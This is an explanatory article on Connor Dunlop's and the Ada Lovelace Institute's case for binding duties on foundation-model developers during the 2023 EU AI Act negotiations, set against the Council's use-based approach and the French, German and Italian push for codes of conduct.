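# Connor Dunlop on regulating foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

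## How foundation models entered the AI Act, and Dunlop's part in the debate

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. For much of 2023, the hardest arguments over it concerned foundation models, which are AI models that one company trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, is one. The final law calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and people in the 2023 debate used both names for roughly the same thing.

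Connor Dunlop took part in the debate over foundation models in the AI Act from Brussels, as European Public Policy Lead of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independently funded British research institute that studies how AI and data affect people and society. He wanted binding duties on the companies that build foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead. The disagreement stems from how the Commission designed the law, well before ChatGPT was released.

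### A law about uses

The European Commission wrote the AI Act as product-safety law. The standard pattern for EU product law is the New Legislative Framework of 2008, which covers goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Under this framework, manufacturers show before sale that a product meets the legal requirements, and national authorities monitor the market afterwards. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the Commission applied this pattern to AI and promised to burden companies only where a system was likely to put safety or fundamental rights at high risk.

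In *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, an interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix (2023), Dunlop described the result as a pyramid. At the top are practices that the law bans outright. Next come high-risk systems, which face most of the requirements. Below them are systems subject only to some transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The law does not regulate the rest. A system's place depends mostly on what someone uses it for, so software that is high-risk in a school or a court may have almost no requirements to meet in an online shop.

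This works as long as a product has a purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version that the member states' governments agreed on, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider has in mind, according to its own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Much of the compliance work depends on this purpose, because the provider has to identify risks and run tests with it in mind. A company that trains a foundation model has no single purpose to test against. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that without a specific purpose, nothing ties the model to a risk category.

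In *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2022) argued that placing safety duties on the maker works for a dishwasher, whose manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, but can fail for AI. For example, an academic posts a training algorithm online, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds that model into a paid service, and a government department buys the service to deal with the public. Only the last step makes the system high-risk. The department may have no access to the model or its training data, and no right under its licence to change either. The academic, the start-up and the cloud company can say that they never intended a high-risk use. Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, blamed a "linear view" of the value chain, in which one company places one system on the market and is responsible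 for it. They identified seven ways the chain can work in practice.

Dunlop told Hendrix that Commission officials say they knew about the models and expected the law to cover them once a deployer (the company that puts a system to use) adopted one in a high-risk setting. This reasoning has some merit, since the danger of a model does depend on what people do with it, and Edwards too thought it impossible to assess a general-purpose system wholly in the abstract. But it relies on the deployer being able to comply. Dunlop gave the example of data governance, where the law requires checks on training data that a company building on someone else's model may never see. He said full compliance was "arguably impossible" for a small firm or a start-up.

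### The Council's Article 4b, and the way out of it

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took three positions on this within a year. A November 2021 draft put the duties on whoever used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose and exempted the upstream provider. Edwards objected that this let off Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies with the data and the technical control. In May 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, took the opposite approach, though it would change sides eighteen months later. Its text would have regulated these models however people used them and set requirements for their training data, as TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* recounts. Member states discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency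 defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

The Czech presidency produced the version that lasted. The member states' ambassadors backed it unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's "general approach", its opening position for negotiations with Parliament (Council of the EU, *General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, twelve days after the ambassadors backed the text, so ChatGPT did not force foundation models into the Council's version, contrary to the common account.

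Article 4b of this text covered general-purpose systems that someone might use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Their developers would have to meet the high-risk requirements, with "possible use" replacing intended purpose. They would also have to give information to the companies building on their systems and keep technical documentation for ten years. The high-risk requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation over which member states keep considerable control. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do this. Developers would then check their own compliance, with no outside body involved.

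Article 4c exempted a developer from Article 4b if the developer had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or the accompanying information. Read alone, the article lets a company avoid its duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and the burden falls back on the deployer, where the Commission had left it.

The rest of the article was stricter. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A developer who learned of misuse had to act against it. Once a company has excluded high-risk uses, any high-risk use is a misuse, and a company with millions of customers can hardly claim that it has no reason to expect one. As written, then, the clause would have exempted few of the big models. In practice, much would have depended on who assessed the developer's good faith,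 which Article 4c did not specify.

### The value-chain article of February 2023

Dunlop's article on the subject appeared on 10 February 2023, two months after the general approach. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, he had previously worked in EU public affairs, where he led his team's work on the AI Act and on the AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal about redress when AI systems cause harm. At the institute, he led efforts to influence AI regulation in Europe, so he was an advocate as well as an analyst.

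He wrote the article with Sabrina Küspert and Nicolas Moës, two other AI policy researchers. The institute published it on its website with a note that the views were the authors' own, not the institute's. In *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) argued that lawmakers could not assign duties sensibly without knowing who controls what between the company that trains a model and the company that offers it to users. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 was already used in more than 600 apps, with over 100 intended purposes among them.

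In their account, control depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). It can then set conditions of access, log what customers do and respond to misuse, but customers may be unable to examine or retrain the model. If the developer instead releases the model as open source, anyone with the computing power to run it can download it, look at its parameters and change them, and the developer loses control over what happens downstream. API access allows more guardrails but concentrates control in the most powerful companies. Open release spreads control more widely, but by early 2023 it had also led to sexist and racist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. The authors called this a difficult trade-off and did not pick a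 side.

They concluded that requirements on design, quality and reliability should be the same however a developer releases a model, and that only the methods of compliance and enforcement should vary. Otherwise, they argued, the law would distort the market. It would also soon be outdated, because other business models already existed, such as custom models for a single client or models that a consultancy resells under its own brand. They wanted regulators with technical expertise, and possibly an "ecosystem of inspection" in which academics and civil society could assess models independently. They also wanted lawmakers to distinguish volunteer open-source developers from companies that release models openly as a commercial strategy.

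The article makes an incomplete case for upstream duties. It explains well why a deployer often cannot fix a model, but it leaves open which duties the developer should carry and how strict they should be, and it does not discuss Articles 4b and 4c. Its central principle was not new, since the Council's definition of a general-purpose system already applied however the developer placed it on the market, "including as open source software". Its lasting part is the map of release routes, for which Bennett School's *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a Cambridge concept note, still cites the article.

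On how to define general-purpose AI, the authors wrote that "a temporary code of conduct might be needed" until methods of measurement had matured. They meant a stopgap for a definition that nobody could yet base on good evidence, and they assumed that the law itself would contain requirements. The line seems at odds with Dunlop's later position because it suggests that he did not object to codes as such, but the authors were not proposing codes in place of legal duties.

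### Parliament's Article 28b

The European Parliament took longer than the Council to reach its position and had ChatGPT in mind when it did. Its two lead committees agreed their text on 11 May 2023. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

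In the European Parliament's *AI act*, the amended text itself, the duties are in Article 28b. They applied to every foundation model, whether the developer sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Before release, the developer had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
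- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on sources and bias;
- design and test the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life;
- follow standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
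- write documentation and instructions that let downstream companies meet their own duties;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know they were dealing with AI. They had to train the models with safeguards against illegal content and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

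Parliament gave its reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. It said that the downstream company does not control how the model is developed and that the two sides have unequal power, so a fair division of responsibility has to include the model's developer. Edwards had said much the same a year earlier. Parliament added that these duties did not make a foundation model a high-risk system.

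Article 28b also had weaknesses. Its requirements depended heavily on the word "appropriate", and it mentioned independent experts only as one example of a suitable method. According to another recital, this was because expertise in conformity assessment was lacking for such models and third-party auditing methods were still being developed. Under Parliament's text, as under the Council's, developers would therefore largely have assessed their own compliance, and the institute's briefing that autumn pressed for more than self-assessment. The article also imposed the same seven duties on a small laboratory as on OpenAI, and according to TIME, this breadth was what worried the Council.

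A later presidency note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described the two approaches as addressing the same concerns but covering different parts of the value chain. This is fair about the motives but rather understates the differences. If nobody could use a model in a high-risk system, its developer had no duties under the Council's Article 4b but all seven under Parliament's Article 28b. Parliament had also written its duties into the law, whereas the Council would have left the Commission and the member states to work out the detail afterwards.

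### Closed doors and an election

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to settle the difference in the trilogue, a series of closed negotiations to agree on a law's final text. The Parliament and the Council do the bargaining because both have to approve the law, and the Commission acts as a broker. Dunlop told Hendrix that people outside "don't always know exactly what's going on in there", and that policy advisers work on the wording day to day between the meetings.

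The negotiations had no formal deadline, but the European elections of June 2024 limited the time available. After an agreement in trilogue, lawyers still had to clean up the text and both institutions had to vote on it. TIME reported an unofficial deadline of February 2024, after which the elections could have delayed the Act until early 2025. The Council's presidency was also due to change hands in January 2024. Negotiators therefore aimed to finish at the fifth trilogue, on 6 December 2023. Even that left little time to spare before the elections, as Gstrein and colleagues record that Parliament's final vote came in March 2024 and the Council's in May.

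The deadline favoured governments that doubted the foundation-model rules, because they had less to lose if the talks ran over. Supporters of the rules risked losing the whole Act, while a doubtful government could object late, as three did in November. Dunlop had contributed earlier, with a briefing for the institute published shortly before the talks resumed in October.

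## What Dunlop asked for in autumn 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a policy briefing for the trilogue negotiators, gives the fullest statement of the demands Dunlop was promoting. The demands are the institute's positions, because it published the briefing in its own name, though it listed Dunlop as the contact and Hendrix credited him with publishing it. Dunlop defended the demands in the 1 October interview, sometimes more tentatively than the briefing stated them.

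### Why regulate the model itself

An error in a foundation model can reach every product that companies build on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that a problem may start in the training data or may appear only once someone uses the model in a hospital or a school, which makes risk harder to locate than in single-purpose software. It quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that products tuned to one version of OpenAI's models could suddenly break when OpenAI adjusted the model. This harm is fairly mild, but it shows that a company can end up with a faulty product without doing anything wrong. Dunlop told Hendrix that these models might become "a new digital infrastructure", and that even their developers say they do not fully understand them.

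His other reason was the data-governance problem. Suppose a start-up sells schools an essay-grading program built on a large model that it accesses through an API. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the start-up has to check the data behind its system, including for bias. It can check the few thousand marked essays it used to adapt the model, but not the text on which the developer originally trained the model, because it has never seen that text.

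The start-up can still test the program from outside, for example by submitting pairs of essays that differ only in dialect and comparing the grades. If one dialect scores lower, the start-up knows that something is wrong but not what caused it. It can reword its instructions to the model, or retrain the model on better examples if the developer allows this. Küspert and colleagues noted that API terms differ widely, with some developers sharing only the model's outputs and others letting customers adapt the model freely. The start-up cannot correct the original data, and it has to repeat its tests whenever the developer changes the model. Switching to an open-source model would help only partly, because a model's parameters do not reveal the texts it was trained on. Every other company building on the same model faces the same problem, whereas the developer could check the data once for all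 of them.

This is a good argument for making developers check their data and pass on what they find, but it does not show that an outside body should approve a model before sale. The case for outside approval depends more on the danger that a model's faults will spread, because a check made after thousands of companies have adopted the model is too late to contain them.

Dunlop partly accepted OpenAI's objection to having its GPT models classed as high-risk systems. When Hendrix raised it, Dunlop said he could "see the point", because risk also comes from where people use a model. He preferred duties written for developers, which he called more refined than a high-risk label. Parliament had taken this approach in Article 28b.

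### What developers would have to do

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the negotiators to adopt Article 28b in full and to drop the Council's Article 4c, which it called a dangerous loophole. It also proposed further duties at each stage of a model's life.

When developers began a large training run, they would have to notify either a national regulator or the AI Office, a new EU regulator that Parliament had proposed. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they used and the results of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The institute chose these two disclosures because they help to identify the models most likely to cause harm. Parliament's text already asked for information on training data, in-house audits, environmental impact and supply chains. Regulators and vetted researchers would also get early access to the model. The purpose was to give regulators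 some warning, since ChatGPT had surprised governments. The institute did not say how large a training run had to be. The evaluation results would have to follow the first notice, because there would be no model to test when training began.

The most demanding proposal was third-party conformity assessment before sale. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to assess products, would examine the developer's quality management system and technical documentation. Accredited auditors with full access to the model's API and data would support the notified body. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe and complied with the law before distributing it widely. Somebody with access to the training data would then already have made the checks that the essay-grading start-up could not make itself.

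Parliament had held back from such a requirement because too few people had the expertise. The institute answered that regulators could rely on independent experts at first and learn from them, and it named four organisations, including Apollo Research, that could already offer audits. It also wanted an EU Benchmarking Institute to develop common tests, so it was asking the EU to create the tests and make them compulsory at the same time. But Dunlop told Hendrix that AI laboratories complain of having no good science of measurement, which is a difficulty for the proposal. A notified body can confirm that a developer kept proper records and followed its procedures, but it cannot certify that a model is safe until someone has settled which test results count as safe.

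After the assessment, the developer would release the model in stages through "structured access", which would limit how people could use, modify or copy it. A small group might get access first, then a larger one, and serious problems at any stage would delay or block full release. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasted this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while still in beta testing. Structured access would also let outside researchers examine a model without receiving a copy, which would ease developers' worries about security and intellectual property.

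Under the proposal, open-source developers could no longer put a new model's parameters online on the first day. They would have to keep the model behind an interface until the regulator was confident about its risks. In February, Dunlop and his co-authors had not taken a side between API access and open release, but the institute now backed API access, at least for the early period. It said this period should last until regulators could see better how the models behave among people and in complex settings, but gave no test for deciding when that had happened.

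Once a model was in use through an API, its developer would have to run a channel for complaints about serious risks, fix the problem if possible, and notify the authorities if not. A teacher who noticed the unfair grades could then report them to the company able to fix the model for every customer. This duty suits API access because a developer cannot fix copies that people have downloaded. Products would also have to name the model they were built on, so that the teacher would know which developer to contact.

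Complaints alone would miss faults that users do not notice, so the institute wanted vetted researchers to have the right to probe models for weaknesses, as they have with large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It also wanted a "safe harbour" to protect people who audit a model in good faith from legal action or retaliation by its developer.

### The AI Office and its funding

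These duties need a regulator that can read the disclosures and act on them. The Commission had originally planned a board of experts from the member states, which Dunlop thought would not be enough. He told Hendrix that enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had run into trouble because it relied mainly on national regulators, and that some smaller states worried they lacked the technical expertise for the AI Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited an assessment by the American think tank Brookings that only Spain, among the EU's five most populous countries, seemed well prepared.

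The institute therefore supported Parliament's proposal for a central AI Office. The office would coordinate investigations that involved several countries, monitor new developments and issue binding guidance. The office or national authorities could inspect developers without warning. The institute wanted the office's funding to match that of regulators in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medicines. It noted that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and argued that an EU body should have well over both.

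Developers above a certain size, measured for example by their spending on training runs, would pay part of the cost through a mandatory fee. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, gets 80 per cent of its funding from the companies it regulates. In the interview, Dunlop said that the institute was keen to explore such fees and that not every developer would pay them. A regulator that depends on fees from a handful of companies may hesitate to act against them. A mandatory fee reduces this risk because a company cannot stop paying the regulator after an unwelcome decision, whereas it could stop paying an auditor it had hired.

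### Extra duties for the most significant models

The tier in the briefing was less definite than the rest. Every foundation model would have to meet Article 28b. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that further duties for the most significant models "could be considered", and that it remained to be seen how to define those models. It suggested several possible measures:

- spending on training runs;
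- the compute used to train the model and to run it;
- the results of capability evaluations;
- the number of businesses that receive the model, for example through an API;
- the number of users, for example more than 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population;
- the number of high-risk systems built on the model.

These measures would pick out different models at different times. A developer knows its spending and compute before release, so a regulator could use them to apply extra checks in time. Numbers of users and customers show how far a model's faults could spread, but they are known only after the model is widely available. A modest model inside thousands of products might count as significant by reach but not by compute, while an expensive laboratory model with few users would count by compute but not by reach.

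The institute preferred not to fix any of these numbers in the law. It thought the most durable solution was to let the AI Office issue binding guidance for particular models, or to have the Act require secondary legislation on the question. If the law did set thresholds, the criteria would need review every 12 months, with the AI Office consulting everyone affected. In its final recommendation, which was firmer than the earlier "could be considered", the institute said the AI Office should have the power to add duties for models it judged uniquely capable or strategically significant. It did not specify those duties.

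Letting the AI Office choose which models face stricter rules remains suitable for longer than a fixed numerical threshold, but developers cannot tell in advance whether those rules will apply to them. The institute wanted changes to the Act's list of high-risk uses to follow clear criteria that courts could review, but it set no such condition on the AI Office's choice of models.

Even the basic tier was demanding. The institute proposed outside assessment and staged release for foundation models in general, so a small laboratory would have faced both unless the AI Office exempted it.

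### Open-source models

Some people in the negotiations wanted to exempt open-source models. Dunlop opposed this, citing Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released for others to download. He told Hendrix that Meta had "massive commercial interest" in doing so, and that a large company with ample resources should comply with the Act however it distributed its model. He also worried that if downstream companies could build on an exempt model, the safety of their products would depend on which model they happened to choose. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that an exemption might hurt the small businesses it was supposed to help, because the duties the original developer escaped could fall on whoever adapted the model.

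This reflected Dunlop's doubt about whether "open source" means the same for AI as for ordinary software. Volunteers can write a program together, but training a foundation model takes data, compute and specialists that few organisations can afford. Dunlop said a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker had informed his view. One of its examples was Google's Android operating system, which was released openly but also gave Google control of a platform on which others built their applications.

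Dunlop called his position "very precautionary" and said the question was not settled. He said new methods, such as training a model across many separate computers, might let smaller groups build foundation models, and that regulators should find ways to lighten the burden on truly open models if these proved to benefit the public. The briefing proposed that the AI Office do this through partial exemptions, for example for models built by open-source collectives or for governments.

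Small developers are the least able to pay for compliance, yet they would have to comply first and hope for relief later. The proposed exemption also depends on a model's public benefit, not its safety, even though a volunteer project can release a model as dangerous as a company's.

### The comparison with medicines and medical devices

The Ada Lovelace Institute justified its heavier demands partly by comparing foundation models to Class III medical devices, the category that the US Food and Drug Administration considers riskiest. Dunlop and Merlin Stein, a doctoral candidate at the University of Oxford, made the full comparison in a discussion paper, *Safe before sale*. The institute published it in December 2023, after the negotiators had reached their deal, but the briefing had already drawn on the work.

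Stein and Dunlop explained the FDA's method with a hypothetical product, software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. The developer proposes a trial, and the FDA must approve the trial's design. The trial runs in 15 facilities with 50 patients each and aims to show 98 per cent accuracy. FDA staff then examine the results, ask for more evidence if they need it, and approve or refuse the product. After approval, they review a sample of patient data every six months, and they can order a recall if something goes wrong. Stein and Dunlop call the points at which the regulator can stop a product "approval gates". Because the developer cannot pass a gate without evidence, it has a strong reason to keep the regulator informed.

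They proposed that foundation models should need approval just before wide release. The developer would submit its documentation, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Uses in critical areas would need a second approval. For example, an energy regulator would still decide whether a model could help run a power system, but the first approval would make the regulator's work much easier. Many of the paper's 16 recommendations match the briefing's demands. Others go further, including those for a register of the chips used for training, a duty to withdraw harmful models, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

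The FDA comparison is weakest on how to define success. The developer of the blood-taking software and the FDA can agree that success means finding the vein, but a foundation model has no such single task. Stein and Dunlop acknowledged that the FDA mostly judges safety in narrow contexts, and that nobody yet understands well where the risks of foundation models begin and spread. Their gate would therefore start with transparency requirements and exploratory evidence, and regulators would set pass marks once they had agreed on tests.

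They identified other problems with the FDA itself. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. They thought support for small firms could help, and pointed to the European Medicines Agency, where the approval rate for small and medium-sized applicants rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020. The FDA also depends on industry for expertise, and about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over five years. It is poor at detecting harms to society, such as discrimination that does not show up in a trial.

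The evidence for the proposal is also limited. It comes from existing literature and interviews with 20 experts, and the paper conceded that many of them may strongly support FDA-style regulation. It did not try to establish whether the FDA's approach was the best one for foundation models.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, doubted that this approach could work for the model itself. It thought FDA-style checks best suited finished applications, and that identifying every possible harm of a foundation model in advance might be too difficult. It suggested looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At minimum, it wanted developers to document their models and training data so that others could evaluate the applications.

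This objection is serious, but it applies to some of Dunlop's demands more than others. Documentation, notice of training runs and complaint channels do not require anyone to foresee every harm. Approval before sale comes much closer to requiring it, because a regulator has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In an early 2024 interview, the European AI Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Dunlop acknowledged the FDA's limitations but said it could teach, for example, ways to reduce the information gap between regulators and the AI industry. An early approval requirement would reduce that gap well, but until regulators had agreed on tests, they would have to rely heavily on their own judgement to refuse a model.

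## November 2023: the proposal for codes of conduct and the case against it

### From a compromise on tiers to deadlock

In late October 2023, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on rules for foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) recounts that at the trilogue of 24 October they moved towards a tiered approach, with some duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful, most of which came from outside Europe. Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models.

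Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. Every developer would have to document what its model could and could not do and show that it had complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) and meet auditing requirements. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which preferred not to fix thresholds in the law, was closer to the Council on this point. Spain added an enforcement plan on 7 November, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The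 Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties, and it could demand access to a model.

The compromise broke down two days later. On 9 November, in a technical committee of the Council, France, Germany and Italy led the opposition to any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The next day the news site Euractiv reported that the entire law was at risk. A later Euractiv article, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), traces the opposition to France, which then gained German and Italian support.

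There had been public signs of this change, though Kohn and van Neerven call it a sudden U-turn. TIME reports that German Chancellor Olaf Scholz said after a Franco-German cabinet meeting in October that the two countries "don't want to affect the development of models in Europe". Later that month, economic ministers from all three countries met in Rome to discuss a joint approach. Spain was therefore negotiating tiers on behalf of the member states while the largest of them were preparing to oppose the idea.

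On Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Germany, France and Italy circulated a non-paper, an informal negotiating document. They asked for codes of conduct instead of rules in the Act. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) predicted that the document would speed up the talks. A Parliament official told Euractiv that the document was "a declaration of war".

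The next day, the Commission offered a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and required developers of all such models to document how they worked. Accounts differ on the rules for the most powerful models. TIME, which saw the proposal, reported that they would be subject only to an additional, non-binding code of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven describe extra monitoring duties for models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first identify by their computing power, and non-binding codes of practice to help developers comply. The journalist Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, also mentions official monitoring. On either account, the Commission's text was weaker than the Spanish draft, and according to Kohn and van Neerven it did not mention sanctions.

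Members of Parliament discussed it with Council and Commission officials on 21 November. They reached no formal agreement, but two officials present told TIME that the text would probably be the basis for further talks. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reports that the member states planned to try again for a common position on that date. On 27 November, nine days before the final trilogue, another technical meeting ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

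### What the non-paper required

The main instrument in Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) was the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's workings, capabilities and limits. A card might contain, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. Publishing a card for each foundation model would be the mandatory part of what the governments called "mandatory self-regulation". The codes of conduct could follow the G7's agreed principles and the draft Act's existing article on voluntary codes.

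A governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies could report developers who broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The governments would consider them only after an observation period, and only if breaches of the transparency requirements had been repeatedly observed and reported but not corrected. Any system of penalties would first require an analysis and an impact assessment.

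This would have been some help to the start-up that sells essay-grading software to schools, which might learn from a card that the model had performed badly on certain dialects. If the card was false, the start-up could complain, and the developer might suffer bad publicity, but the start-up could not make the developer correct the card or the model. A developer could also publish an accurate card about a badly biased model and still meet the mandatory requirement, because the non-paper set no minimum level of performance. Parliament's Article 28b, by contrast, would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks as well as describe them.

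The three governments still conceded that developers had some obligations to downstream companies, since a law that regulated only applications would have no reason to require model cards. The dispute was therefore about the extent of those obligations and who would enforce them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties. In a post that Meyer quotes, he said this was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

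### The governments' case

France, Germany and Italy could fairly claim that they were defending the AI Act's original design as a law about uses of AI. The law would still apply to high-risk products built on a foundation model, so people would have some protection even if the model itself was left out. On this view, separate rules for models would be what Kohn and van Neerven describe as a "regulation within regulation".

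Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, compared foundation models to programming languages. People can use the same language to write banking software or a virus, and nobody expects its designers to certify every program in advance. Mensch told TIME that regulation should target "applications, not infrastructure", and that only this kind was enforceable. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, also said in October that regulation should cover use cases, but not the underlying technology at all.

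The governments also objected to "un-tested norms", with good reason, since even supporters of regulation accepted that methods for testing foundation models were still developing. Amending an EU law is slow, so if lawmakers choose the wrong requirements, companies may have to follow them for years. An observation period would let regulators see what went wrong before deciding what to forbid. This is a reason to delay rules on how well a model must perform, but not a reason to exempt developers from penalties for failing to publish a model card, which the governments described as resembling existing industry practice.

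Their economic argument was that Europe would lose its few developers. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, warned that smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha might struggle to comply with rules that very large ones could manage. A German spokesperson told TIME that regulating the models "too much too early" would hold back the companies at the forefront. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, said the Act could "kill" the company. Public money was also at stake. President Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and in August Germany had promised to raise its funding for AI research to nearly €1 billion over two years.

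The governments' reasons for opposing tiers are less clear, since tiers would have put the heaviest duties mostly on American companies. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they argued that if binding rules applied only to the large providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and go elsewhere. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the rest of their case because it assumes that customers value regulation. In March 2025, the European think tank interface drew the opposite conclusion from a similar premise, arguing that compulsory outside assessment helps small developers, who cannot employ as many experts as large companies and would benefit from a bigger and cheaper market for assessments.

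The governments also did not speak for all of European business. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing cited the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, among those worried that small companies would carry duties better suited to the original developers. Meyer notes that the creative industries wanted developers to be open about their training data. In the United States, President Biden's executive order, issued shortly before the Spanish draft, required developers of very large models to run safety tests and report the results to the government. European rules would therefore have added to requirements that leading American developers already faced at home in late 2023, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

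The companies that opposed regulation had excellent access to the governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Andrulis met the entire German government at its cabinet retreat in August 2023. French, German and Italian officials met technology companies at a summit in October, after which Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation". In France, O and Mensch both sat on a government committee on generative AI, and O had helped to organise a letter from more than 150 executives opposing Parliament's text. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft at the time, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, so its position was less purely European than its supporters suggested.

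This evidence shows that the companies had access, but not that they changed anyone's mind. A government may want a domestic AI industry without being lobbied, and the idea of regulating uses was older than Mistral. But France's change of position since May 2022 looks suspicious because Mensch and two colleagues founded Mistral in 2023.

### Dunlop's answer to self-regulation

Dunlop is not known to have commented publicly on the non-paper between the breakdown on 9 November and the December deal. He was busy with the negotiations, and later told the European AI Fund that the run-up to the final trilogue had been "all consuming". His interviews before and after that period address the issues the non-paper raised, so they give a fair idea of where he disagreed with it.

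Dunlop had conceded to Hendrix on 1 October that risk also comes from where people use a model. The three governments went further and said that the inherent risks lay in applications "rather than in the technology itself". This is too strong, because the AI Now Institute had argued earlier in 2023, as TIME reports, that developers may violate people's privacy when they collect training data. That harm occurs before anyone has built an application, so no rule about applications can prevent it. The governments could reply that the EU's privacy law already covers it, but they would then be relying on a law that regulates developers.

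Most other harms, like the unfair essay grades, appear in an application, but only the model's developer may be able to remove their cause. Mensch's comparison with a programming language fails on this point, because a foundation model learns its behaviour from training data and its customers cannot look up what that behaviour will be. A programming language has published rules, and a programmer who gets a wrong result can usually find the faulty line. If a language sometimes put its own mistakes into other people's programs, as a foundation model can, we would expect its maker to fix it.

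This supports duties for developers, but it does not show that the duties must be binding. Dunlop's case for binding duties rests on his claim about incentives. In the European AI Fund interview, he said that at critical junctures companies would "prioritise corporate incentives over safety" unless there was a strong regulatory framework. He was discussing the planned code of practice under the final Act, which he expected to be voluntary and led by industry. He said history showed that such a code was unlikely to hold companies to account. He wanted all the relevant stakeholders to take part in it and the EU to make the results binding through secondary legislation. He objected to codes without legal force, and the codes in the non-paper would have had very little.

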